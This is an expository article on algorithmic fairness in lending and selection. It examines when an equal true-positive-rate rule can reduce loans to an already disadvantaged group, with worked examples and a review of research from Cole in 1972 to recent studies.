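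These groups also show why high inequality within the protected group is not enough. Scores averaged 25.6 for Black people and 54.0 for white people, with standard deviations of 22.8 and 28.7. Relative to the average, the Black group's scores were much more unequal, although raw scores are only a rough guide to inequality in success probabilities. The gap in selection rates was too large for that inequality to outweigh.

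Whether the reversal can happen also depends on how the lender defines success. The 2016 paper reports that people at the 620 cut-off had an 18 per cent chance of defaulting on some account but only about a 2 per cent chance of defaulting on a given new loan. The reversal cannot happen if the gap in selection rates is at least as large as the protected group's failure rate. With the top five deciles accepted, the gap is about 40 percentage points, so a lender that defined success as repaying the new loan could see the reversal only if more than about 40 per cent of all Black applicants would default on it.

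### Newer tests

A study can show the reversal only if it reports each group's selection rate before and after a constraint on true-positive rates. Most studies report only the gap between groups, which can close because one group's rate rises or the other's falls.

In *One Threshold Doesn't Fit All* (2022), Meursault, Moulton and colleagues used a panel of American credit records from 2000 to 2021 to compare people in low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods with everyone else. A neighbourhood counted as low- or moderate-income if its median income was below 80 per cent of the surrounding area's. The researchers excluded people already in default, and trained a traditional model and a more flexible machine-learning model to predict who would avoid falling 90 days behind on payments over the next two years.

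With one cut-off for everyone, creditworthy people in the poorer neighbourhoods were about 6 percentage points less likely to be classified as good risks. Equalising the true-positive rates therefore meant a lower cut-off for those neighbourhoods, which selects more of their residents, the opposite of the reversal. Meursault and colleagues found that the lower cut-offs also classified more people who later defaulted as good risks, and that the trade-off was better with the more sophisticated model.

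*When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) is the broadest recent test. It covers eight evaluations in criminal justice, income prediction, law school, consumer credit, farm lending, health, education and a benchmark collection. Two use the same law-school data, so there are seven independent sources. The largest models used samples of 100,000 records, and the smallest evaluation had 395 students. In each case, Narla used a standard software tool to set group-specific cut-offs for a finished model.

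The constraints were demographic parity and equalized odds, not equal opportunity. Equalized odds also covers people who would fail, so it can move the cut-offs differently from equal opportunity. Most of the results are gaps. The equalized-odds gap fell from 0.528 to 0.007 for one law-school model and from 0.056 to 0.039 for one health model, but these figures don't show whose selection rate changed.

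The income data are a little more informative. Under equalized odds, one model's positive prediction rate for Black respondents rose from 72 to 83 per cent of its rate for white respondents. For American Indian respondents, a group of 214, it rose from 61 to 100 per cent. The reversal would normally lower this ratio, since the protected group's selection rate falls while the other group's stays the same or rises. However, Narla gives the ratios without the underlying rates.

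A ratio between groups can be misleading, as an example from consumer lending shows. One model originally flagged borrowers in the lowest income quartile as likely defaulters 2.8 times as often as those in the highest. The adjustment reduced that ratio to 0.97, but it also raised the share flagged from under 4 per cent to about 40 per cent in every quartile, when only 20 per cent of borrowers defaulted. A lender that refused everyone flagged would have approved about 60 per cent of the poorest quartile, down from more than 96 per cent before the adjustment.

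This result resembles the reversal but isn't evidence of it. The original model used its default cut-off, while the adjusted one chose cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to accuracy among defaulters and among repayers. Narla acknowledges that the study changed both the objective and the constraint and did not separate their effects. A proper test would hold the institution's objective fixed.

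In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) used 168,550 student records from a public college in Ontario to test six adjustments to a model that predicts which students will complete their programmes. Equal opportunity was one of their three fairness measures. Two of the adjustments favoured groups that were already ahead, because the researchers' implementations used a group's size to decide whether it was disadvantaged. Liu and colleagues identified a different cause. Selection also means something different here, because students whom the model rates as likely to succeed get no call from an adviser. A higher selection rate could therefore leave more struggling students without help.

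*Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) tests methods that limit several gaps between groups, including the gap in true-positive rates, to 0.05 or 0.10 in criminal-justice and income data. It reports the remaining gaps and how often the methods intervened, but these figures again don't show which group's selection rate changed.

None of these studies tests a hiring system, and none documents a clear reversal in real data. This is only weak evidence that reversals are rare, because most of the studies omit the figures needed to detect one. The credit results suggest that a reversal is unlikely where the protected group is far behind at every level. Reversals are more likely to be found where the two groups' selection rates are already close, because a modest difference in inequality is then enough to give the protected group the higher true-positive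 rate.

Such cases would be easy to miss. In the earlier example with smoothly varying probabilities, the true-positive rates were 75 and 72.6 per cent. A study would need about 2,700 people in each group who would succeed if selected for a difference of that size to exceed twice its standard error.

### How to test for the reversal

Anyone with data on scores, outcomes and group membership can run the test, but US lenders often lack data on group membership. The Federal Reserve explains that creditors generally may not collect applicants' race or ethnicity except for mortgages. For its own study, it had to get this information from Social Security records.

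1. Convert each group's scores into success probabilities, using records that played no part in training the model. In Narla's education data, one model fitted its training records perfectly, and cut-offs chosen on those records widened the selection gap from 0.235 to 0.363. Cut-offs chosen on held-out records narrowed it to 0.007.
2. Apply the break-even point to both groups, and calculate their selection rates and true-positive rates. Set aside very small groups. One of Narla's criminal-justice results had an equalized-odds gap of 1.000, the largest possible, which fell to 0.296 without groups of fewer than 30 people.
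3. Look at the group with the lower selection rate. If its true-positive rate is also lower, or equal, the reversal cannot occur. If its true-positive rate is higher, the equal-opportunity rule will either reduce its selection rate or leave it unchanged.
4. To find out which, go through the possible true-positive rates from 0 to 100 per cent. For each one, find the cut-off that produces it in each group and add up the institution's utility. Choose the rate with the highest total, and compare the protected group's selection rate there with the one from step 2. Responsibly has code that does this for the 2003 data, with a default costing five times what a repayment earns.

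Datasets usually lack outcomes for rejected applicants, so they have larger gaps for groups that are rejected more often. Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) show that US lenders reject Black and Hispanic mortgage applicants substantially more often than white and Asian ones. Lenders therefore know least about outcomes in the groups that a fairness rule is most likely to cover.

The 2003 data partly avoid the problem by counting default on any account, so someone who was refused one loan still has an outcome if they had a credit card or another debt. But the Federal Reserve had no outcome for 15,403 of the 148,568 white people with a score (about 10 per cent), or for about 14 per cent of Black people with a score. Another 14,364 white people had no score. Repayment is also hardest to predict from other people's records when someone has little or no credit history.

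A lender can use the inequality applied to the 2003 scores even without knowing whether rejected applicants would have repaid, because it can observe everything on the right-hand side. In the 5,000-applicant example, the ratio of repaid loans to rejected applicants is 360/600, or 0.6, in group A and 1,800/2,000, or 0.9, in group B. Dividing 0.6 by 0.9 gives two-thirds, so the reversal occurs if rejected applicants in A would repay less than two-thirds as often as those in B.

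The lender cannot tell from its records of past loans whether A's rejected applicants had a 10 per cent or a 50 per cent chance of repaying. The records would be the same in both cases, but at 50 per cent the equal-opportunity rule would increase A's loans. A calibrated score gives an estimate, but if the lender has checked the calibration only on people it accepted, the estimate for everyone else is an extrapolation.

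A more reliable method is to accept a small random sample of the applicants the lender would normally reject. In the example, 100 such loans in each group would cost about $60,000, compared with an expected profit of $720,000. About 10 borrowers in A and 50 in B would repay, a ratio of 0.2. This is far enough below two-thirds for the lender to be confident that A has the higher true-positive rate.

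## Whether equal true-positive rates are the right test of fairness

A lender that ran this test and found the higher true-positive rate in group A would still have to decide whether the gap is unfair. Group A loses loans under the equal-opportunity rule, and that loss helps correct a wrong to B's good borrowers only if the gap is unfair. Computer scientists and philosophers disagree about whether it is, and experts on college and employment tests had much the same argument in the 1970s.

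### The objection from infra-marginality

Critics of the rule judge fairness at the cut-off. In a longer 2023 version of their paper, written with three co-authors, Corbett-Davies and Goel point out that common legal and economic ideas of fairness concern the margin. On this view, an institution treats two groups alike if the least promising person it selects from each has the same chance of success. A true-positive rate is infra-marginal, meaning that it also depends on people away from the cut-off, so it can differ between groups that face the same standard.

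Their main example is screening for diabetes. Using survey data on about 15,000 American adults, they estimated each person's risk from age, body mass index and race. About 11 per cent of Asian Americans and 9 per cent of White Americans have the disease. If doctors screen everyone with a risk of at least 1.5 per cent, they screen 81 per cent of Asian Americans and 69 per cent of White Americans. To screen both groups at the same rate, doctors would need a threshold of 2.2 per cent for Asian Americans and 1 per cent for White Americans. They would then miss some Asian Americans whose risk is high enough to justify a test and screen some White Americans whose risk is too low.

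For almost every set of smooth risk distributions, the best common threshold provably violates both demographic parity and equal false-positive rates. This theorem does not cover true-positive rates, but similar reasoning applies to them. Suppose a lender's true-positive rates are equal across groups, and some of group A's accepted applicants then become slightly less likely to repay while staying above the break-even point. Group A's true-positive rate falls, so the rates are no longer equal, even though the lender makes the same decisions.

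The gap between two groups' true-positive rates can be small under a common threshold. In the diabetes example, everyone below the threshold has a risk under 1.5 per cent, so these people account for less than 3 per cent of the cases among Asian Americans and less than 6 per cent among White Americans. Both true-positive rates are therefore above 94 per cent, and doctors who use the common threshold come close to satisfying the equal-opportunity rule. The gap is large only when an institution rejects many people who would have succeeded, as the lender does in group B of the 5,000-applicant example.

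That lender holds both groups to the same break-even point, so no one it rejects in B has as good a chance of repaying as someone it accepts in A. Once the lender equalises the true-positive rates, the hundred people who lose the lottery in A are refused loans even though each is at least as likely to repay as someone in B who gets one.

In *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness*, Biswas, Deshpande and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure based on this complaint, the share of people whose decision differs from the one a single threshold would give them. In simulations and in data on income and medical expenses, they found that enforcing group constraints such as demographic parity increased this share. They concede that the measure needs each person's true probability, which is often unknown in fields like lending. It also does not show the direction of the error.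 In the 5,000-applicant example, it is 2 per cent both under equal opportunity, which gives A a hundred fewer loans than a single threshold would, and under demographic parity, which gives A a hundred more.

The objection is stronger in medicine than in lending. A screening threshold of 1.5 per cent balances the harms and benefits to the patient, so using a different threshold is bad for the patient. The lender's threshold of 0.6 balances the lender's costs and benefits. It excludes an applicant with a 0.5 chance of repaying, who may be better off with a loan, so the common threshold may not give everyone the decision that is best for them. Corbett-Davies and Goel limit this part of their argument to decisions that affect only the person concerned and whose value is widely agreed.

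For contested decisions, they make a different argument. In a simulated college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them, they tested five fairness criteria based on cause and effect. For every policy that met one of these criteria, another policy admitted both more students from the disadvantaged group and a better-prepared class. One of the five, counterfactual equalised odds, includes a version of the equal-opportunity requirement but also covers applicants who would not graduate, so the result does not show how equal opportunity would do by itself.

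### Hedden's coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argued from an example that gives no reason to suspect discrimination. Each person receives a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. A predictor reads the labels and predicts heads for every coin labelled above 0.5. Room A has twelve coins labelled 0.75 and eight labelled 0.125. Room B has ten labelled 0.6 and ten labelled 0.4.

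Each room should produce ten heads. The predictor correctly identifies nine of the ten in room A but only six in room B, because most of room A's coins are clear cases and all of room B's are close calls. The true-positive rates are therefore 90 and 60 per cent. Hedden checked eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and this predictor violates every one except calibration. He concludes that none of the other ten, including equal true-positive rates, is a necessary condition of fairness.

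The reversal occurs with different coins. Suppose ten people in room A have coins with a 0.8 chance of landing heads and ten have coins with a 0.2 chance, while in room B twelve people have 0.6 coins and eight have 0.35 coins. An institution gains one unit for each person it selects whose coin lands heads and loses one for each whose coin lands tails. To maximise its expected gain, it selects 50 per cent of room A and 60 per cent of room B, with true-positive rates of 80 and 72 per cent. It can equalise the rates with the smallest loss by dropping one person with a 0.8 coin from room A and keeping all twelve people with 0.6 coins in room B.

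Hedden's conclusion concerns predictions, and only secondarily the decisions people base on them. He accepts that unequal rates may be evidence of some other unfairness. He also suggests that where society's background conditions are unjust, setting different thresholds for different groups may sometimes be the best response, which leaves room for the equal-opportunity rule as a remedy.

*People are not coins*, a reply to Hedden (summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute), contrasts loan applicants with the coins in his example. Each coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, but a lender has to estimate an applicant's chance of repaying from other people's records. Hedden acknowledges several such differences, including that race and gender, unlike the rooms in his example, influence how people behave and which features a predictor can use. He answers that a single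 counterexample is enough to show that a criterion is not necessary for fairness. This is logically correct, but it leaves open whether equal true-positive rates matter when a group's scores are vague because the institution never collected good data on it.

### The complaint of B's good borrowers

Defenders of the rule judge fairness by how the lender treats applicants who would repay. In the 5,000-applicant example, the unconstrained lender refuses such applicants far more often in group B than in group A. By this measure the lender wrongs group B, whatever group A's history, and a rule that removes A's advantage works as intended.

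A defender can also blame levelling down on how a profit-maximising lender complies with the rule. The lender could comply by making more loans in B, and it cuts A's loans only because that costs less. Comparing true-positive rates could then still be the right way to detect unfairness, and the reversal would show only that two measures of disadvantage can differ on which group is behind.

Ben-Porat and colleagues made this disagreement exact. Let v be what a loan is really worth to a borrower, and u what the regulator assumes it is worth. A group's welfare is the average value of the loans it receives, per member:

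W(group) = average of (value of a loan × chance of getting one)

The regulator requires equal welfare as measured by u. If u is 1 for everyone, this requirement is demographic parity. For equal opportunity, u is 1/m for a borrower who repays and 0 for one who defaults, where m is the group's overall success rate. By the theorem, if the same group is worse off under the utility-maximising rule by both u and a second welfare measure, v, then equalising u leaves that group at least as well off by v as before.

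In the theorem, the lender maximises profit, knows everyone's chance of repaying and can make as many loans as it likes, and no type of applicant expects to lose from a loan. The best common level of u lies between the two groups' unconstrained levels, so everyone in the group with the lower level who already had a loan keeps it. That group therefore cannot be worse off as measured by v either.

The case in Corollary 3.6 does not meet the theorem's main condition. If every applicant values a loan equally, A is behind when measured by v, while B is behind when measured by u. For such cases, Ben-Porat and colleagues add a weak converse, which states that the group behind on v never gains. Applied to A, this gives a weaker form of the corollary.

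v treats a defaulted loan as a benefit to the borrower, but A's disadvantage doesn't depend on this. Suppose a repaid loan is worth 1 to the borrower and a default is worth −d. The unconstrained lender lends only to people with a 0.9 chance of repaying, so each loan is worth 0.9 − 0.1d on average in both groups. A gets 0.4 loans per head and B gets 0.5, so A is behind whenever the loans are worth having on average, which is when d is below 9.

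B falls behind only when the regulator divides by each group's number of would-be repayers. The first version of the paper by Ben-Porat and colleagues left out this division. Without it, the rule would equalise repaid loans per head, and A would keep its 400 loans but gain none, because the lender's cheapest option would be to refuse 400 people in B. The theorem guarantees only that the disadvantaged group does no worse.

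The paper also gives a test for regulators who know v only roughly. If u and v never differ by more than a factor of α, and the two groups' welfare as measured by u differs by more than a factor of α², the rule cannot harm the disadvantaged group. Equal opportunity cannot pass this test if people who default get any benefit from their loans, because u is zero for them while v is positive, so no finite α bounds the ratio between the two.

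### Who pays for poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues also argued that the rule makes the institution bear the losses from what it doesn't know. A common threshold does not do this. Corbett-Davies and Goel show why in the 2018 version of their paper, using the example of redlining, the illegal practice of denying loans by neighbourhood. A bank could base its risk estimates on neighbourhood alone and ignore income and credit history. If people in the same neighbourhood default at similar rates whatever their group, these estimates are calibrated. The bank can still use them to turn away creditworthy minority applicants who live in risky areas.

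Suppose the lender in the 5,000-applicant example ignores everything about group A except its average, so that all 1,000 of its applicants score 0.42. The score is calibrated and the threshold is the same for everyone, but no one in A gets a loan. Ignoring the other information costs the lender $120,000 in profit. Under the equal-opportunity rule, the lender would have to lend to about 643 applicants in A chosen by lottery, and its profit would be about $484,000, compared with $690,000 if it used the full score. The rule raises the loss to about $206,000, which gives the lender a stronger reason to collect data on individual applicants in A.

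In the reversal, the lender finds B hard to judge, and the rule can weaken its incentive to learn more about the group. If the lender could find out which of B's applicants at 0.5 will repay, it would gain $400,000 without the rule but only about $297,000 with it. B would then have the higher true-positive rate, and the lender would have to refuse some of B's applicants who would repay in order to match A's rate. Meanwhile, A's good borrowers bear part of the burden of the lender's uncertainty about B.

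### The same criterion in 1972

Cole proposed equal true-positive rates as a fairness criterion for hiring and college admissions tests in *Bias in Selection* in 1972, 44 years before Hardt, Price and Srebro. He called it the "equal opportunity model", and other researchers called it the conditional probability model. A report from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, lists it among three prominent models of test fairness but credits it to Darlington.

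Cole also anticipated the argument about who should bear the burden of poor prediction. When a test predicts poorly for a group, few of its members get high predicted scores, so an institution that wants only the best prospects selects few of them. She thought applicants should not suffer because the institution had failed to find a good test. Under her model, the institution has to make up for a poor test by selecting more of the group.

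She compared the rival rules on invented pools of 100 minority and 400 majority applicants competing for 100 places. In one pool, the test score predicts performance equally well in both groups, but the minority's average score is one standard deviation lower.

| Rule | Minority applicants selected | Majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|
| Highest predicted performance | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Selection in proportion to each group's success rate (Thorndike) | 13.3% | 21.6% |
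| Equal opportunity (Cole) | 16.4% | 20.9% |
| Bonus for minority applicants (Darlington) | 20.0% | 20.0% |

The first row shows whom a utility-maximising institution with a fixed number of places would select. Equal opportunity selects more than three times as many minority applicants. It cannot select fewer than utility maximisation in this pool, because the two groups' scores form bell curves of the same width and the minority's is centred lower.

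Another of Cole's pools comes closer to the conditions for the reversal, because the test predicts performance better for the minority. *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection* (Su, 1976) lists the correlations between test and performance as 0.6 for the minority and 0.4 for the majority. But only about 16 per cent of the minority could succeed, compared with half of the majority, and this difference outweighed the better prediction. Choosing the highest predicted performers selected two minority applicants, while equal opportunity selected ten.

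Cole also swapped the two groups' data and found cases in which the usual methods were unfair to the majority by her criterion. With the data behind the table swapped, the institution selects 46 per cent of the minority if it picks the highest predicted performers. Her assumptions imply that it would select about 24 per cent of them under equal opportunity. But this minority has the higher scores, so it is not disadvantaged in the way that group A is.

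### Petersen and Novick's critique

Petersen and Novick, whose critique circulated in 1974 and appeared in a journal in 1976, objected that such minorities exist. By Su's account, they considered selection with Japanese or Chinese Americans as the minority and white Americans as the majority. In that case, Cole's and Thorndike's models would both set the lower cut-off for the majority, making access harder for the minority. Critics had noticed that Cole's criterion could reduce a minority's selection more than forty years before Liu and colleagues, who added that this can happen to a group that already has the lower selection rate.

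Petersen and Novick also found that Cole's model uses the wrong conditional probability. An institution knows an applicant's score and has to judge the chance of success. The model instead compares the chances of selection given success, which nobody can observe yet.

They also argued that the model contradicts itself. If people who would succeed should have equal chances of selection, then people who would fail should presumably have equal chances of rejection, and the two requirements generally lead to different cut-offs. In the 5,000-applicant example, the unconstrained lender rejects 93.1 per cent of would-be defaulters in A and 83.3 per cent in B. The lender can equalise these rates most cheaply by making about 63 more loans in A, whereas equalising true-positive rates leads it to make 100 fewer.

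Cole's paper suggests an answer. She bases an applicant's claim on the ability to succeed, and describes fairness as "not the opportunity to fail but the opportunity to succeed". On that view, people who would default have no claim to equal treatment as a class, so the second requirement does not follow from the first. This does not address the point about conditional probabilities, because the institution still can't tell which applicants have the claim.

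Su proposed to settle the matter by having institutions state how much they value each outcome in each group, such as accepting someone who succeeds or rejecting someone who would have succeeded. They would then choose the cut-offs with the highest expected value. Any other rule implies values of its own. Choosing the highest predicted performers implies the same values for both groups, while Cole's model tends to give more weight to successes in the group with the lower average and less accurate predictions.

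In the reversal, the equal-opportunity rule implies values for a repaid loan that are hard to defend. The lender in the 5,000-applicant example earns $400 from any repaid loan, but under the rule it behaves as if a repaid loan earned about $67 in group A and $450 in group B. At $67, a loan to someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying only breaks even, so the lender is willing to draw lots among A's best applicants.

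### Which disagreements are about facts

Better information would settle some of this. B's 2,000 rejected applicants may really have only an even chance of repaying, or they may just appear to because the lender has poor data on them. A trial with more data would help to show which is true. Researchers can also measure how much a default harms a borrower, and test whether lenders under an equal-opportunity rule buy better data or refuse more people.

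Two people could accept every number in the 5,000-applicant example and still disagree about which group the lender treats unfairly. If a lender owes fair treatment to people who would repay, then the 1,000 good borrowers it refuses in B have a complaint, even though it cannot identify them. If it owes equal treatment to people who look equally reliable when they apply, then the hundred people in A who lose the lottery have a complaint. Someone who cares about each group's access to credit would look first at the selection rates of 40 and 50 per cent, and object to any rule that reduces the lower one.

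## Judging rules by what they do to the group

A loan that ends in default can leave the borrower worse off than a refusal would have, so a group that gets fewer loans has not necessarily lost anything. Counting every loan as a benefit ignores this harm. Liu and colleagues built their analysis around it, and the reversal is one of several results they found.

### The outcome curve

They measure how a group fares by the average change in its members' credit scores. A borrower gains c₊ points by repaying and loses points by defaulting (c₋, a negative number), while anyone the lender refuses keeps the same score. The expected change for a borrower with score x is

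Δ(x) = c₊ρ(x) + c₋(1 − ρ(x))

In the simulations, repayment adds 75 points to a borrower's score and default subtracts 150. A loan therefore raises the borrower's expected score only if the chance of repayment is above 150/225, or two-thirds. The borrower's break-even point may differ from the lender's.

The group's average change is the sum over everyone selected:

average change = Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

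The outcome curve plots this average against the group's selection rate. A lender accepts the applicants most likely to repay first, so each further borrower adds less than the one before, and the curve is concave. It starts at zero, rises as long as the next borrower can expect to gain, and then falls. If nobody in the group has a better than two-thirds chance of repaying, it falls from the start.

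Liu and colleagues say that a rule does active harm if it lowers the group's average score. It does relative harm if it leaves the average lower than the utility-maximising rule would, even if the average still rises.

In the 5,000-applicant example, a loan adds an average of 52.5 points for someone with a 0.9 chance of repaying and subtracts an average of 127.5 points for someone with a 0.1 chance. Group A's curve therefore climbs to 21 points at a selection rate of 40 per cent, then falls, crossing zero at about 56.5 per cent. The utility-maximising rule happens to select A at that peak rate. Equal opportunity reduces the gain to 15.75 points by lending to 30 per cent of the group, and demographic parity reduces it to 8.25 by lending to 50 per cent. Both do relative harm, but demographic parity does more than twice as much as equal opportunity, even though it gives A more loans.

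Demographic parity also does active harm if lending to A at B's unconstrained rate would lower A's average score and A is a small enough part of the population (Corollary 3.3 in the paper). In the 2003 credit data, this happened with the lender that broke even at 80 per cent.

Even when equal opportunity raises A's selection rate, as its supporters expect, it can raise it too far. In the version of the example where A's weaker applicants have a 0.5 chance of repaying, the rule raises the rate to 52.9 per cent. The extra borrowers lose an average of 37.5 points each, so A's average gain falls from 21 points to 16.2. By this measure, A does almost as badly as in the reversal.

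### When fewer loans are a loss

Whether the reversal harms A depends on where the utility-maximising rule had put the group on its curve. Liu and colleagues assume that any loan the lender expects to profit from also raises the borrower's expected score. In their lending model, this means that a default is worse for the lender than for the borrower, relative to what each gains from repayment. They justify the assumption on the grounds that a bank can lose the whole loan but earns only the interest. Under this assumption, the utility-maximising rule never does active harm, and a lender that cuts A's loans turns away people who could expect to gain.

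The lender in the 5,000-applicant example is not strict enough to protect borrowers. A default costs the lender 1.5 times what a repayment earns, while a borrower who defaults loses twice what they would gain by repaying. The lender therefore breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.6 and the borrower at 0.667. This gap does no harm in the example only because no applicant falls within it.

Suppose A's 400 strong applicants had a 0.65 chance of repaying instead of 0.9. The lender would still profit from them, but each would lose 3.75 points on average. The equal-opportunity rule would still cut A's selection rate, to about 31.6 per cent. The cut would now help the group, because A's average score would fall by 1.2 points instead of the 1.5 under utility maximisation.

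The model also treats refusals as harmless. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a refusal may lower a credit score, though by much less than a default does, and they show how to add this effect to the curve. If each refusal lowered a score by 50 points, A's average score would fall by 9 points under the utility-maximising rule, 16.75 under demographic parity and 19.25 under equal opportunity. Equal opportunity is worse for A than demographic parity whenever a refusal lowers a score by more than 37.5 points.

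Averages can hide differences between individuals, so Liu and colleagues suggest studying individual outcomes next. Of the hundred people in A who lose their loans, about 90 miss a gain of 75 points and about 10 avoid a loss of 150. B gains an average of 26.25 points under all three rules, so A falls behind by 5.25 points without a constraint and by 10.5 under equal opportunity. Liu and colleagues expect, "under natural assumptions", that the group with more wrongful refusals will fall further behind. Here B has more wrongful refusals and still pulls ahead, because the lender's approvals also matter and B gains more per head.

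Selection can be a burden, as in the bail decisions described earlier. If detention is equally bad for everyone, the outcome curve is a straight line sloping down from zero, so a rule that selects fewer people from a group leaves that group better off.

The worrying case is then a group that judges already detain more often but whose true-positive rate is lower. We can apply the example's numbers to defendants, with the success probability now meaning the chance of a violent crime and B making up a fifth of the defendants instead of four-fifths. Without a constraint, judges detain 50 per cent of B and 40 per cent of A. Equal opportunity would make them detain 80 per cent of B, because raising B's true-positive rate reduces utility less than lowering A's when B is the small group.

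### Rules that leave A's loans alone

A regulator could keep the equal-opportunity idea and avoid the reversal by requiring only that A's true-positive rate be at least as high as B's. In the example, A's rate is already higher, so the lender changes nothing and A stays at 40 per cent. If A's rate were lower, the lender would do what it does under the ordinary rule. This one-sided rule can therefore raise A's selection rate but cannot lower it.

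This costs the lender nothing in the example, but it doesn't help the thousand good borrowers whom the lender refuses in B, and A still has the lower selection rate. The regulator must also decide in advance which group deserves protection. When A is behind, the lender may comply partly or wholly by refusing people in B, so the rule moves the risk of levelling down to B.

A stricter version would forbid lowering either group's true-positive rate and require the lender to raise the lower one. The lender would then have to lend to 80 per cent of B, at a cost of $120,000. Of the 1,200 extra borrowers, 600 would repay and be better off, but the other 600 would default, and each of them would lose twice as much as each repayer gained. B's average gain would therefore drop from 26.25 points to 15.

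Liu and colleagues propose an outcome-based rule that does not compare groups. The lender maximises A's average score change while giving up at most a fixed amount of profit. They prove that the best policy is again a cut-off. The lender selects from A until it reaches the peak of the outcome curve or the limit on lost profit, whichever comes first.

In the 5,000-applicant example, A is already at the peak, so this rule changes nothing either. The rule makes a difference when the lender refuses applicants who would gain from a loan on average. For instance, a lender that earns $250 on a repaid loan and loses $1,000 on a default breaks even at a repayment probability of 0.8. It refuses applicants with a 0.7 chance of repaying, although each would gain 7.5 points on average. A loan to one of them costs the lender $125 on average, so a budget of $10,000 pays for 80 loans and adds an expected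 600 points to the group's total.

Liu and colleagues accept that the rule is only as good as the outcome model's predictions. If a default took away 200 points instead of 150, the same 80 borrowers would lose 7.5 points each on average, and the lender would have spent $10,000 harming them. The rule also ignores B and gives no loans to people in A below the borrower's break-even point, including those who would repay.

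The table compares the rules in the 5,000-applicant example. Its last row shows the extreme form of a Rawlsian rule, which helps whichever group is worst off.

| Rule | Selection rates, A and B | Profit ($ thousands) | Average score change, A | Average score change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility-maximising | 40% and 50% | 720 | +21 | +26.25 |
| Equal opportunity | 30% and 50% | 690 | +15.75 | +26.25 |
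| Demographic parity | 50% and 50% | 670 | +8.25 | +26.25 |
| One-sided | 40% and 50% | 720 | +21 | +26.25 |
| Raise the lower true-positive rate | 40% and 80% | 600 | +21 | +15 |
| Outcome-based | 40% and 50% | 720 | +21 | +26.25 |
| Rawlsian, with no weight on profit | 100% and 100% | 220 | −55.5 | +7.5 |

No rule in the table gives either group a higher average score than the utility-maximising rule does. This is because, in this example, the utility-maximising rule already gives a loan to everyone who can expect to gain from one.

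### Helping the worst-off group

In the comparison of Rawlsian and egalitarian rules that Valdrighi and colleagues made in November 2026, the lender minimises a weighted sum:

(1 − λ) × lender's loss + λ × unfairness

The weight λ runs from 0 to 1. A group's own loss counts either all refusals or only refusals of people who would have repaid. Unfairness is the larger of the two groups' losses under a Rawlsian rule, and the difference between them under an egalitarian rule.

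They prove that raising λ under a Rawlsian rule never raises either group's cut-off, so no group's acceptance rate falls. Refusing a profitable applicant from the better-off group costs the lender money and does nothing for the worst-off group, so the lender has no reason to do it. Under an egalitarian rule, such a refusal narrows the gap between the groups, so the better-off group's cut-off may rise.

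Which group counts as better off depends on the measure. If only wrongful refusals count, A is better off in the 5,000-applicant example, with 6 per 100 members against 25 in B. (Valdrighi and colleagues divide by everyone in the group, whereas the true-positive rate divides by the group's good borrowers.) A lender that had to equalise wrongful refusals per member would cut A's loans from 400 to about 189, a bigger reversal than under equal opportunity.

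The proof assumes that the success probability rises continuously with the score in each group and that there are people at every score. It also assumes that the lender can make as many loans as it likes, and the guarantee fails if the number is limited. Bachmat and Livni Navon study the Rawlsian idea, which they call max-min fairness, with a fixed number of places. They show that max-min fairness coincides with equal opportunity if the groups have equal success rates, the institution uses every place, each group could benefit from more places, and the institution has enough freedom in how it allocates them.

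When success rates differ between groups, a rule designed to help the worst-off group can do it active harm by lowering its average score. Bachmat and Livni Navon measure a group's benefit as the number of its selected members who succeed, divided by the group's size. By that measure, A is the worst-off group in the example. To bring the groups level, a lender with exactly 2,400 loans would have to increase the number given to A from 400 to about 677. All the extra loans would go to people with a 0.1 chance of repaying, and A's average score would fall by about 14 points.

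Bachmat and Livni Navon also prove that max-min fairness can lose an arbitrarily large share of the total successes. They prefer an adapted form of proportional fairness. The original version maximises the product of the groups' benefits, which falls when one group gets very little but also when total benefits shrink, so the loss of successes stays within a fixed limit. The rule can still give most places to the group that the institution knows less about.

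Valdrighi and colleagues were mainly interested in what happens after the loans. In their model, scores rise after repayment and fall after default, and the lender then applies the same cut-offs to the changed population. Their main theorem says that, under a Rawlsian rule, putting little or no weight on fairness can be a mistake for everyone. If accepting a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point leaves that person cheaper for the lender to deal with later than a refusal would, then some larger weight gives the lender a loss no higher and the worst-off group an outcome no worse, with at least one of them strictly better. (If only wrongful refusals count, refusals must also not lower scores more than defaults do.)

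A loan at the break-even point costs the lender nothing on average, and if the borrower repays, the higher score makes the next loan profitable. The comparison counts only the lender's loss in the second round, which makes generous rules look better than they are. For small changes it does so only slightly, because loans just below the break-even point lose very little.

An egalitarian rule requires more conditions to hold. The lender must gain more from the disadvantaged group than it loses by refusing good customers in the other group, and the disadvantaged group must not overtake the other group.

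They tested this in simulations with 500,000 applicants drawn from the 2003 credit data for Black and white Americans. A default cost the lender five times what a repayment earned. Both kinds of rule lowered the cut-off for Black applicants. The Rawlsian rule left the white cut-off at around 600, but the egalitarian rule raised it to 700 when λ was near 0.4. Under the egalitarian rule, the lender's later loss was lowest with no weight on fairness, because the profit it gave up on white applicants, who were the large majority, outweighed any gains elsewhere.

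The Rawlsian results depended on how much repayment helped. With a gain of 37.5 points per repaid loan and a loss of 150 per default, every weight below about 0.09 was worse than some larger one. With a gain of 150 points, that limit rose to about 0.27, where the cut-off for Black applicants was about 550, compared with 655 under the utility-maximising rule.

A third simulation gives a reason to distrust lenders' own evidence of success. Valdrighi and colleagues assumed that repayment never raised a score and that default lowered it by 150 points. A lender that judged itself by accuracy then seemed to benefit from lending to more Black applicants, even though their average chance of repaying fell. Defaults had lowered some of these applicants' scores, so when the lender later refused them, it counted the refusals as correct. The apparent benefit disappeared when the lender counted only gains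 and losses on loans it had made.

### Levelling down in other settings

Other studies have found fairness rules that hurt every group, by several different routes.

The welfare losses that Hu and Chen found arise in a support vector machine, a learning method that separates two classes with a boundary. Tightening the fairness constraint moves the boundary, which changes decisions in both groups. Hu and Chen also showed that any such classifier implies a set of weights on different people's welfare, which critics can then dispute.

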